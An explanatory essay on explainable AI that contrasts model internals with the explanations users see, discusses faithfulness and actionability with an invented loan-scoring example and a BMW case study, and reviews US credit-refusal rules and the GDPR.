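# Model internals and the explanations shown to users: what people need in order to act on AI outputs

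## What the model computes and what the user is told

An AI system that scores a loan application, checks an X-ray or answers a question computes its output using numbers it learned from data. The people who use the output see a list of factors, a coloured chart, a paragraph of reasons or, with many language models, text that looks like a train of thought. They rarely see the computation itself. *Model internals* are the weights, intermediate values and steps that turn an input into an output. A *presented explanation* is whatever a user sees as the reason for that output. Explainable AI is the field that produces and tests such explanations. Much of its difficulty arises because the internals determine the result, but the doctor or the rejected applicant acts on the explanation.

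### A loan model that anyone can read

Take an invented lender whose model has three inputs:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 3 × debt payments + 10 × years in current job

Income is measured in thousands of dollars a year, and debt payments as a percentage of income. The lender approves anyone who scores 400 or more. An applicant earns $40,000, spends 40 percent of it on debt and has been in the same job for two years. The score is 300 + 160 − 120 + 20 = 360, so the lender refuses the application.

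The model consists entirely of the formula. Anyone who has the formula can reproduce every decision the lender makes, including decisions about future applicants. But it does not determine which of the three inputs to blame for this refusal, because that depends on the person or standard the applicant is compared with.

A refusal letter might give two reasons: debt payments too high relative to income, and too little time in the current job. The lender must choose whom to compare the applicant with before it can derive these reasons from the formula. The list also omits the numbers. A reader couldn't tell from it that the applicant missed by 40 points, or that income earns points apart from its effect on the debt percentage.

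Under the formula, the applicant could gain the missing 40 points by earning $50,000, cutting debt payments to about 26.7 percent of income, or staying four more years in the job. Cutting debt payments to 30 percent and staying one more year would also work. Whether any of this is useful advice depends on facts outside the formula. The inputs can also change together. A pay rise makes the same debt payments a smaller share of income, so if those payments stay at $16,000 a year, the applicant reaches 400 at an income of about $46,100 rather than $50,000. But if the rise comes from a new employer, the years in the job reset to zero and the applicant loses 20 points.

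### Why nobody can read a large neural network this way

Suppose we change the loan model so that debt counts double for anyone with less than three years in their job. Each percentage point of debt now lowers this applicant's score by six points and the score of a colleague with five years' service by three, so no single number describes the effect of debt. A single rule of this kind is still easy to state.

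In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, and nobody wrote these dependencies down as rules. Each layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero). The results go to the next layer. After a few layers, an applicant's income has been combined with everything else in the application, so an extra thousand dollars can affect one applicant's result differently from another's. Large language models do this with billions of weights, none of which has a label like "income". The network is still technically a formula, but a company could publish all of it without helping its customers understand why they got a particular answer.

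Researchers have learned things about these internals, but users can't yet act on the findings directly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what current methods offer a developer trying to fix a failure. They point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, "not which pixels activate".

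Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes explanations as inherently simplified, and potentially imprecise, approximations of how a language model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that an approximation loses information, so the explanation will not match the model on some inputs. A lender using a loan model with three inputs can avoid this problem by disclosing the formula. That doesn't work for a large network, so its explanations have to be judged by how much information they lose and whether the loss matters.

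### Faithful, plausible, actionable

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to the person who reads it. This distinction comes mostly from Jacovi and Goldberg, who complained that many researchers conflated the two, often without naming either. *Actionability* is how far an explanation lets a particular person make a decision or take a step that they otherwise couldn't. Orgad and colleagues similarly require research on model internals to lead to decisions that people would not have made without it.

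An explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack the other two.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network, and the refusal letter reports, correctly, that a certain value in layer 7 combined with another in layer 9 to push the score down. That is faithful as far as it goes. The applicant has no reason to find it convincing and can do nothing with it. (An engineer at the lender might be able to, which is why the definition of actionability mentions a particular person.)

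Suppose the lender uses the three-input formula again and tells the applicant that credit conditions have tightened this quarter. The formula has no term for credit conditions, so the statement is false as an explanation of the model's output, though most people would believe it. It also gives the applicant nothing to correct or improve.

An explanation can help people act on a model's answers even when it is neither true nor convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. When the answer is right, the system marks content words at random; when the answer is wrong, it marks random punctuation. A user who sees marked punctuation finds the explanation absurd and rightly distrusts the answer. Users of this system would make better decisions, even though the markings would have nothing to do with how the model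 reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. The example is extreme, but the same reasoning applies to any explanation that tends to look better when the model is right.

The mismatch that worries researchers most is an explanation that is convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because whether the explanation is faithful has legal consequences. They also argue that people cannot check faithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives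 a newer example, in which a language model's internals are described as the model "deciding to soften bad news". The description sounds right, but that is not evidence that it is accurate.

An explanation can also be faithful and easy to believe, yet mislead its reader about what to check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a credit refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method for choosing reasons, proposed by researchers at one US bank, splits the joint effect evenly, 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by the full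 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The letter correctly reported the largest shares under one way of dividing the blame, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle whether that way is the right one. A bare list of factors does not specify how those factors relate to the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or a bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. "You missed a payment" names a fact that was enough for refusal but did not make the difference, because the lender would have refused the applicant anyway for the bankruptcy. Standard tests of faithfulness differ in the same way. Some check whether the named factors suffice for the output, while others check whether the output changes when a tester removes them. Shanklin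 and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Researchers also disagree about whether faithfulness concerns the steps inside the model or only its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's "true reasoning process". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test compares how well an observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question with and without the explanation. The two readings give the same result for the loan formula, but they can differ when, for example, a language model says it carried the one in an addition that it computed another way. Its description predicts the right sums even though it is wrong about the steps. The definition used here, what produced the output,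 leans towards the steps, but an outsider can often test only whether an explanation predicts behaviour.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for ways to judge when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for some tasks or some kinds of input.

The term "actionability" leaves open what counts as an action. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. They counted changes of belief as actions, alongside things like opening a patient's record or telephoning a pharmacist. One doctor, asked what they would do on learning which variables the model used, said they would probably trust the application more. Designers should want to know about this effect, but an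 explanation that is merely plausible can raise trust just as well, so it is safer to count only decisions and steps as actions. Mansi and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations did well on technical measures, but the people using them at work still reported that they could do little with them.

### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Two terms in the literature sound like they mark the distinction between internals and explanations, but different writers use them in nearly opposite ways.

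Technology companies mostly use "interpretability" to mean understanding how a model works internally. *Interpretability versus explainability*, a page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as examining a model's weights and features to learn exactly why and how the model generates predictions. Explainability means describing the model's behaviour "in human terms". In AWS's example, a news outlet uses a neural network to sort articles into categories. The outlet cannot follow the network's workings, but by comparing articles with predictions it discovers that the network puts business stories mentioning sports organisations under Sports. IBM's *What is AI interpretability?* makes a similar distinction between understanding a model's architecture and justifying its output, often afterwards. In a 2019 briefing quoted in XAI Tutorials' *Terminology*, the Royal Society, Britain's national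 academy of sciences, also says that interpretability implies some understanding of how the technology works, while explainability implies that a wider range of users can understand a conclusion.

David Broniatowski assigns the words the other way round in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367, 2021). He uses "explanation" for the mechanism that led to an output and "interpretation" for what the output means for a person's goals and values. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. When an algorithm rejects a would-be tenant, the explanation is a set of coefficients, the applicant's figures and a result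 below the threshold, and the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and ought to build one.

Broniatowski takes this from experimental psychology, particularly fuzzy-trace theory. The theory holds that people store both the exact details of what they see and its gist, and prefer to base decisions on the least precise version that still makes a meaningful difference. On that view, the applicant with 360 points can do more with "pay down debt before you reapply" than with the formula, even though the formula is more exact. Broniatowski's interpretation corresponds only roughly to AWS's explainability. AWS's term still covers why the model behaves as it does, put in ordinary language, while Broniatowski's covers what the result means for the person who has to decide.

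People don't follow either scheme consistently. AWS has since archived the whitepaper that contained its page. Another of its guides, *Machine learning model interpretability with AWS* (2022), by Akinfaderin, Chasse and colleagues, uses "interpretability" in the title but opens with what end users need, and acknowledges that there is no standard definition of explaining a model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and so did seven of the 15 practitioners and researchers whom Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Ten of the 15 tied interpretability to a model's inner workings, and ten tied explainability to its outputs, which suggests that the industry usage is more common, at least in this small sample.

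In the sections that follow, "interpretability" means only the study of model internals, as it does in the industry. "Explanation" has its everyday meaning of anything someone offers a user as the reason for an output, whether or not it is true.

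## Who will act on the output, and what they need to know

Anyone supplying an explanation needs to know who will read it and what that person will decide, so the first step is to list the readers and their decisions. Without such a list, the explanation tends to suit engineers. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 report by Bhatt and colleagues that most explanation tools in use helped machine learning engineers debug their own models.

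### One refusal, five decisions

For the invented lender, which refused an applicant with 360 points because approval takes 400, the list might look like this:

| Person | Decision | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Confirm the refusal, override it or ask for documents | Does the score rest on anything I know to be wrong or incomplete? |
| Applicant | Dispute the refusal, reapply later or try another lender | Are my figures right, and what would get me to 400? |
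| Risk manager | Keep, restrict or withdraw the model | For which kinds of applicant does the score go wrong? |
| Engineer | Correct the data, the code or the model | Which values and steps produced this score? |
| Product owner | Launch, change or drop the service | Does the model earn its cost, and can staff and customers work with it? |

Suppose the debt figure of 40 percent includes a car loan that the applicant finished repaying last month. The correct figure is 25 percent, and the score should have been 405. The loan officer has the applicant's file open but can catch the error only if the screen shows the figure the model used, because "debt payments too high" looks equally reasonable either way. The applicant could catch it too, probably faster. If the figures are right, the applicant will want to know how to gain 40 points and how long that would take.

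Explanations of single refusals don't help the risk manager much. Under the lender's formula, someone who earns $20,000 and spends 60 percent of it on debt scores 500 after 30 years in the same job, so the lender approves the loan. Reading every refusal letter wouldn't reveal this weakness, because these applicants are approved. To find it, the risk manager needs to know how the formula scores all applicants and how often the approved ones default.

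The engineer needs the stored values. If the application form lets people skip the date they started their job, and the software records a blank as zero years, everyone who skipped it loses points. Their letters would give "too little time in current job" as a reason. That reason accurately describes what the model did with its inputs, but it doesn't help the engineer find the bug.

Brown's *Why companies need artificial intelligence explainability* summarises four worries, relevant to the product owner, that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found in companies: the system's value is unproven, its workings are opaque, its accuracy can drift as the world changes, and staff may apply its results mindlessly to new cases. Explaining individual outputs addresses the opacity. For the other three, the product owner mostly needs results over time and rules about where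 the model applies.

The table lists decisions rather than job titles because job titles are a poor guide to what people need. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems for *Explainable AI*. Most had worked in more than one role, and people in the same group could have quite different responsibilities. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they were getting. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. Some had to explain the system to others, as a loan officer does when a rejected applicant calls.

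Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Who needs to know what, when?* that a model's position within a larger system also affects who needs an explanation and what kind. They interviewed 30 employees of a large technology company about projects that analysed text. In one project, a service that identified influential people in medicine for pharmaceutical companies, the model's output was close to what the client used. In another, a classifier sat deep inside a platform for finding obligations in legal contracts. They didn't interview clients or end users, so their account of what those people want is second-hand.

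Asking people what they need to know can miss information they don't know to ask for. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations who built or used language models. Of these, 53 percent mentioned design decisions as something they or others needed to know about, 47 percent the system's reasons for an output, 22 percent its limits and 2 percent its confidence in each output. Several people responsible for deploying these systems admitted that they didn't know what harms the systems could cause, so they couldn't ask for the relevant information. The 2 percent result therefore doesn't show that few people need confidence figures.

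Mansi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking doctors and teachers what they would do. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI recommendation on the screen, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. From their answers, the researchers derived 12 kinds of information linked to 60 kinds of action. The kind that came up most often was material from outside the model that participants could compare with the recommendation, from sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines, research papers and state teaching standards. One doctor also wanted to know who had rejected the recommendation before, because a pain specialist's rejection would mean more than a third-year resident's.

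### What people at work ask of an explanation

Studies of people who use AI at work suggest six criteria for a usable explanation. It should be relevant to the decision, use familiar terms, take little effort to read, state its confidence and limits, offer a possible next step, and give grounds for challenge. An explanation can meet the first three criteria without being true, but the last three depend at least partly on accurate information about the model or the data it used.

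An explanation can be correct and still irrelevant to the decision. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a highlighted breast scan. The highlighting correctly marks a lesion, but the radiologist had already found it and needed help with the diagnosis or the next step.

Familiar terms came up repeatedly in the interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) with 20 finance professionals, mainly from European institutions. One, a data scientist, had shown a business team charts from SHAP, a popular method of *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a model's output. The team was used to regression coefficients, fixed numbers like the 4, 3 and 10 in the lender's formula, and couldn't follow the charts. The data scientist ended up sorting the relationships by hand into linear, inverse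 and complex ones. The paper cites another study in which SHAP increased finance managers' trust, but people can trust a chart without being able to explain it.

The names of the inputs need to be familiar too. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) proposes a questionnaire for checking this and cites evidence that users care more about understanding the inputs than understanding model internals.

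Translating explanations into familiar terms can introduce errors. One of the finance professionals used a language model to put SHAP's numbers into plain words. Another warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and said such text needs constant manual checking.

How much effort people will put into reading depends on what they already know. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), experts who used AI as an assistant found detailed explanations a nuisance, while trainees found short ones insufficient because they were still learning how to make the decision. The systems they used gave both groups the same explanations. Deadlines also matter. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees said that financial crime investigators have to clear their cases in one to three days.

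These three criteria are easy to satisfy with an invention, such as the lender's false statement that credit conditions had tightened.

A statement of confidence or limits can be checked against the model's record, although it describes how often the model is right, not how it reaches its answers. It also has to mean something to the reader. In Mansi and colleagues' study, a teacher who was told that a model was 95 percent accurate wondered what happened to the other 5 percent of students and how many of them would know how to correct the result.

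Explanations also have limits. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) includes a test in which an AI system gives an invented applicant, Alex, a score of 31 and declines the application. One question is whether on-time payment is the most important factor for all applicants. An explanation of Alex's score alone can't answer that, though a reader might easily think it does.

People who already understand an explanation often still ask what to do next. An engineer at a company that sells fraud detection told Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, in *Identifying XAI User Needs*, that claim investigators could see why the model had flagged a claim but responded, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?" Whether a suggested step involves a claim about the model depends on who takes it. Telling an investigator to call the repair shop is advice about investigating, but telling a loan applicant "Cut your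 debt payments to 30 percent of income and we will approve you" is a claim about the model. That claim is false under the lender's formula, and the applicant could spend a year finding that out. Even a true claim may be no use to the applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a perfectly faithful explanation can include a recommendation to change one's age.

Someone who wants to challenge an output needs to see the data the model used and know whom to contact. The doctors and teachers also wanted to know how quickly anyone would respond. One doctor thought 20 minutes was reasonable for a medical question, and a teacher said they would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error. This kind of information led to more actions outside the system, such as speaking to a colleague, than any other. Some people have a legal right to reasons, but a list of reasons without the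 underlying figures would not have exposed the repaid car loan.

### The goodwill study at BMW

Haas and colleagues followed the whole process at BMW, from listing the people involved to asking them what they thought of the result. BMW sometimes contributes to the cost of repairs after a car's warranty has run out, not because it legally has to but because it hopes to keep customers loyal. Dealers submit these goodwill requests on behalf of customers. Of 688,879 requests, the company's existing rules could handle about half, and human assessors had to decide the other 339,391. BMW had developed a model that recommends what share of the cost to cover, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Its recommendations closely matched assessors' past decisions, but staff were reluctant to use a system whose reasons they couldn't see.

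Haas and colleagues divided the work into six phases: identify the people involved, choose a type of explanation, design its presentation, build it, test it technically and ask the users about it. They sorted the people into three groups. Assessors decide individual requests. Specialists, including business staff, internal auditors and managers, make sure that decisions follow company strategy. IT experts build and run the system. Under the plan, an assessor and the model would each reach a decision independently, and the assessor would consult the explanation if the two decisions differed.

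The first survey covered 36 people working on goodwill in one national market: 16 assessors, eight specialists and 12 IT experts. They read non-technical descriptions of four types of explanation, with examples, and rated how useful each would be on a five-point scale. The types were typical past cases, if-then rules, rankings of inputs by their contribution to the output (feature importance), and *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have had to be different for the output to change.

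All three groups in the survey considered feature importance for individual cases the most promising type of explanation. The specialists and IT experts were especially positive about it, and the assessors' ratings differed significantly from theirs. The groups also differed in how they rated past cases, but not significantly in how they rated rules or counterfactuals.

The researchers had expected staff to prefer rules, because BMW already used a rule-based system, and specialists to want an overview of the whole model. They suggest that the old rule system had grown so complicated over a decade that it put people off. But they also admit that respondents rated all four types of explanation as useful, with little difference between them, and that many may not have understood how the types differed. The survey is therefore weak evidence that feature importance suited these people best.

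The researchers then used SHAP to produce the explanations and designed four ways to present them:

- a plain list of the strongest factors for and against a higher payment
- a text that weighed those factors against each other and compared the model's recommendation with what the dealer had requested
- a chart in which arrows push the recommendation up or down from the average
- a chart that follows the recommendation factor by factor, with written descriptions

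In the second survey, 11 assessors, six specialists and six IT experts chose their favourite format. The text with the comparison got the most votes, and the preference for it was statistically significant both among the assessors and among all 23 respondents. Its estimated share of the overall vote was uncertain, between 31 and 69 percent. In a group of six, at least four people had to choose the same format for the result to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a preference among the specialists or the IT experts.

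The preferred text contained less information about the model than the charts did, because it ranked the factors without showing how large each one was. Haas and colleagues hadn't expected people to prefer text. They suggest that it may come more naturally to people without a technical background, and that decision-makers who must present decisions to customers might prefer text because they can repeat it.

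The technical tests are a reason to keep such a text short. The researchers made tiny changes to requests, such as adding a month to a car's age, and recalculated the explanations. The two or three most important factors stayed the same in the vast majority of cases, but the top five changed in about half. A text listing five reasons could therefore change after a trivial correction, and a reader who sees only a ranking can't tell that the last reasons were nearly tied with others. In another test, the researchers replaced the inputs with random values, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The model's errors rose sharply at first and then levelled off, which the researchers took as evidence that the rankings were faithful to the model.

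In the second survey, the typical respondent in each group also agreed that the explanations had increased their trust in the system and expected it to help them do their job. Haas and colleagues emphasise that the groups didn't differ significantly, but a test on groups this small can easily miss a real difference.

The study measured preferences and self-reported trust. It didn't compare assessors who had explanations with assessors who had none, or measure whether anyone made better decisions. Measuring that would take an experiment, which would be hard to score here because no goodwill payment is objectively correct and the model had learned to imitate past decisions. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead staff to rely on the system too much. BMW funded the work and employed two of the five authors.

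### What researchers measure and what users ask for

Studies of explanations often emphasize users' impressions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 studies that had tested explanations on people, and found 30 properties that researchers measured as signs that an explanation was meaningful. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether it is understandable, compact or correct. Seventeen concern the user's dealings with the AI system, including whether the system seems competent, honest or benevolent. Only two concern results, namely whether people did the task better and whether they discovered anything new.

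The same team interviewed five people at each of two financial companies. One company lends to businesses, and its AI system shows staff the chance of approval and the three main factors behind it. The other sells the fraud detection system, which shows insurance staff a risk score and five factors. People at both companies stressed that explanations need to provide a next step, but only one of the 73 studies had tested whether they did.

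Interviewees at the fraud company also said that investigators wanted the indicators connected into a fraud scenario, because five separate indicators didn't give them the "full picture". Nobody at the lender asked for this, probably because approving credit mostly involves checking factors one at a time. At both companies, staff combined the output with information that the model didn't have, such as qualitative facts about a business. The fraud company's interviewees were developers and consultants, so they were reporting what their customers' staff wanted.

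Turning the list into a story could make the explanation less faithful. The list contains five factors and their weights, so a writer has to add the connections between them. The story describes a claimant buying a policy, staging an accident and inflating the bill, although the model may only have added up five signals. An investigator would probably find the story easier to act on, but it would be safer to label it as one possible scenario to check than to present it as the model's reason.

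### Actionable interpretability and the question of truth

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues wrote that they want researchers to judge work on model internals by what it enables people to do. They call such work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions with a purpose beyond interpretability research, such as improving performance or safety. They assess actionability on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action works.

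Research that starts low on both dimensions can still lead to practical uses. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that looks up stored values, but they didn't recommend any action based on this. Others later used the idea to edit particular facts in a model, and tested the edits. Orgad and colleagues therefore don't ask every exploratory paper to be actionable.

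Developers who want to select training data or remove a behaviour need analysis of individual examples and methods of changing the model. Engineers who deploy a model need explanations of its errors to debug failures. Experts such as doctors can check the model's reasoning when the explanation uses concepts from their field. End users need a general reason in ordinary language to decide whether to trust or override an output. Policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system to enforce rules.

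The lender's engineer, loan officer and risk manager fit this list reasonably well. The product owner and the refused applicant, who can't override anything, have no obvious place on it. Orgad and colleagues leave advice on how to obtain a different outcome mostly to a neighbouring field they call actionable explainability.

An obvious objection to rewarding explanations for being useful is that some useful explanations may be false. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that "the metric moved" will become the only progress anyone recognises, and that researchers will stop asking separately whether they have learned anything about the model.

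Orgad and colleagues reply that applying research tests it more strictly, because a finding that works in practice is more likely to reflect how the model works. This argument is convincing for engineers. Suppose researchers claim to have found the component that compares items when a language model sorts a list. If altering it swaps exactly two chosen items and changes nothing else the model does, the claim has passed a serious test. Orgad and colleagues include faithfulness among their criteria for actions that change a model.

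For people who only use the output, they propose different criteria: whether the explanation improves performance on the task, whether people understand it, and whether it stays consistent across similar cases. Faithfulness isn't among them, and a false explanation could still be consistent. They also note that researchers often measure non-experts' understanding by asking whether an explanation seems coherent and reasonable, which measures plausibility. So the objection holds for this part of the proposal. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which marks content words when an answer is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would do well on task performance. If it always marked the same words and punctuation in a given text, it could also pass the consistency criterion.

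Moshkovitz and colleagues take a better position, that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. They allow an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. A loan officer deciding which refusals to double-check might be in that situation. The applicant is not, because an applicant who is told that time in the job was the problem, when the model didn't use it, may turn down a better job for no reason.

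Academic researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to the model more often than they test it with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56 percent as claiming to test faithfulness and 11 percent as including a user study. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nearly a quarter had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it, about 12 percent had run a user study, and 44 percent had struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users.

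An explanation must be true to be useful when the right decision depends on a fact about the model. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that a "concrete task" remains vague until researchers specify the possible facts, the available actions, what the person sees and how each choice will be scored. In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether to flag a model, and the relevant fact is whether its training data included toxic comments.

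Once researchers have specified all this and how often each combination of facts and information occurs, they can calculate the best scores anyone could achieve with and without the information provided. If the two scores are close, no explanation could have helped much, so a disappointing result doesn't mean the explanation was bad. Hullman also points out that an explanation computed from the model and its inputs can help people get closer to the best possible score but can't raise it.

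Hullman recommends recording what people believe as well as what they do. In the lender example, researchers could show applicants a refusal letter and ask how likely they would be to get approved if they cut their debt payments from 40 to 30 percent of income and changed nothing else. The formula gives 390 points, so the lender would still refuse. A letter that left applicants confident of approval would fail this test, even if they found it clear and said it had increased their trust.

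## What the law requires people to be told

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit has to state its main reasons, but it doesn't have to explain how its model works. In the European Union, a person refused by an automated system can ask how it used their data, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a complex formula is not a sufficient answer. Both legal systems distinguish between giving people a reason they can use and disclosing how the system works. Both require the reason to be accurate but give the person few ways to check it.

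### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. A lender can send the reasons with its decision or tell applicants how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B, which requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones.

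The regulation explicitly rules out answering that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So the invented lender can't simply write "You scored 360 and needed 400", which is accurate but only restates the refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites a 1976 Senate report on why applicants should be given reasons. People who know the reasons can try to improve their credit status or correct a lender that acted on wrong information, and a bare score doesn't help them do either.

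Under the CFPB's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But it needn't describe how or why the factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The comments set no fixed number of reasons, though they advise that more than four are unlikely to help.

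Lenders also have a choice of method that can change the reasons. One approved method finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Suppose that people who just passed the invented lender's threshold earn $45,000 on average, spend 32 percent of it on debt and have been in their job for two years. For all applicants, the averages are $48,000, 28 percent and eight years. The refused applicant, with $40,000, 40 percent and two years, falls short by these amounts:

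| Factor | Points below people who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 |
| Debt payments | 24 | 36 |
| Time in current job | 0 | 60 |

A letter that gives two reasons would list debt and income under the first method, and time in the job and debt under the second. Both lists are correct for the same formula and applicant. Under the comments, lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method.

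When a lender uses both a model and a loan officer to decide, it must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a range that neither passes nor fails the applicant and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages.

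When a lender uses a credit score in refusing someone, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Because these factors explain only the score, listing them doesn't satisfy the lender's separate duty to explain its decision, which may have depended on other things.

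### The circulars on complex algorithms

The 2022 circular dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify accurately why they had refused credit. The CFPB concluded that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses. A lender could not use a complex algorithm that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods was no defence.

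An endnote addressed *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. It described them as approximations of the model and added that lenders must still be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It didn't specify a test or say how close the approximation had to be.

The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample refusal forms when those reasons didn't specifically and accurately explain a refusal. In an example summarised by the law firm BH Law PLLC, an AI system refuses an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even though the lender might see the profession as a sign of low future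 income. An applicant given that reason might send in more payslips, even though they were refused because of their profession.

In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The agency said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance. It also planned to cut its enforcement back to what statutes require. It complained that many guidance documents had gone beyond the law, but didn't give either circular as an example. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some documents. The CFPB's web page for the 2022 circular doesn't mention the withdrawal, so readers can easily mistake the circular for current guidance.

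The withdrawal did not repeal ECOA, Regulation B or the official comments. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amended rule removes liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes alters the duty to give reasons.

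A lender that ticks "insufficient income" when its model scored profession would therefore still seem to break the rules, because the comments require reasons to describe the factors actually scored. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning that a lender may not use a model it can't explain, and the only passage in this guidance that called for validating post-hoc explanations. The agency most likely to act on either point has also said it will do less. In its withdrawal notice, it points out that the Federal Trade Commission, banking regulators and the states share much of its jurisdiction.

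### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The person can usually also contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

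The main issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, was how much information is "meaningful". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, despite the refusal.

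In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The company supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK appealed, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

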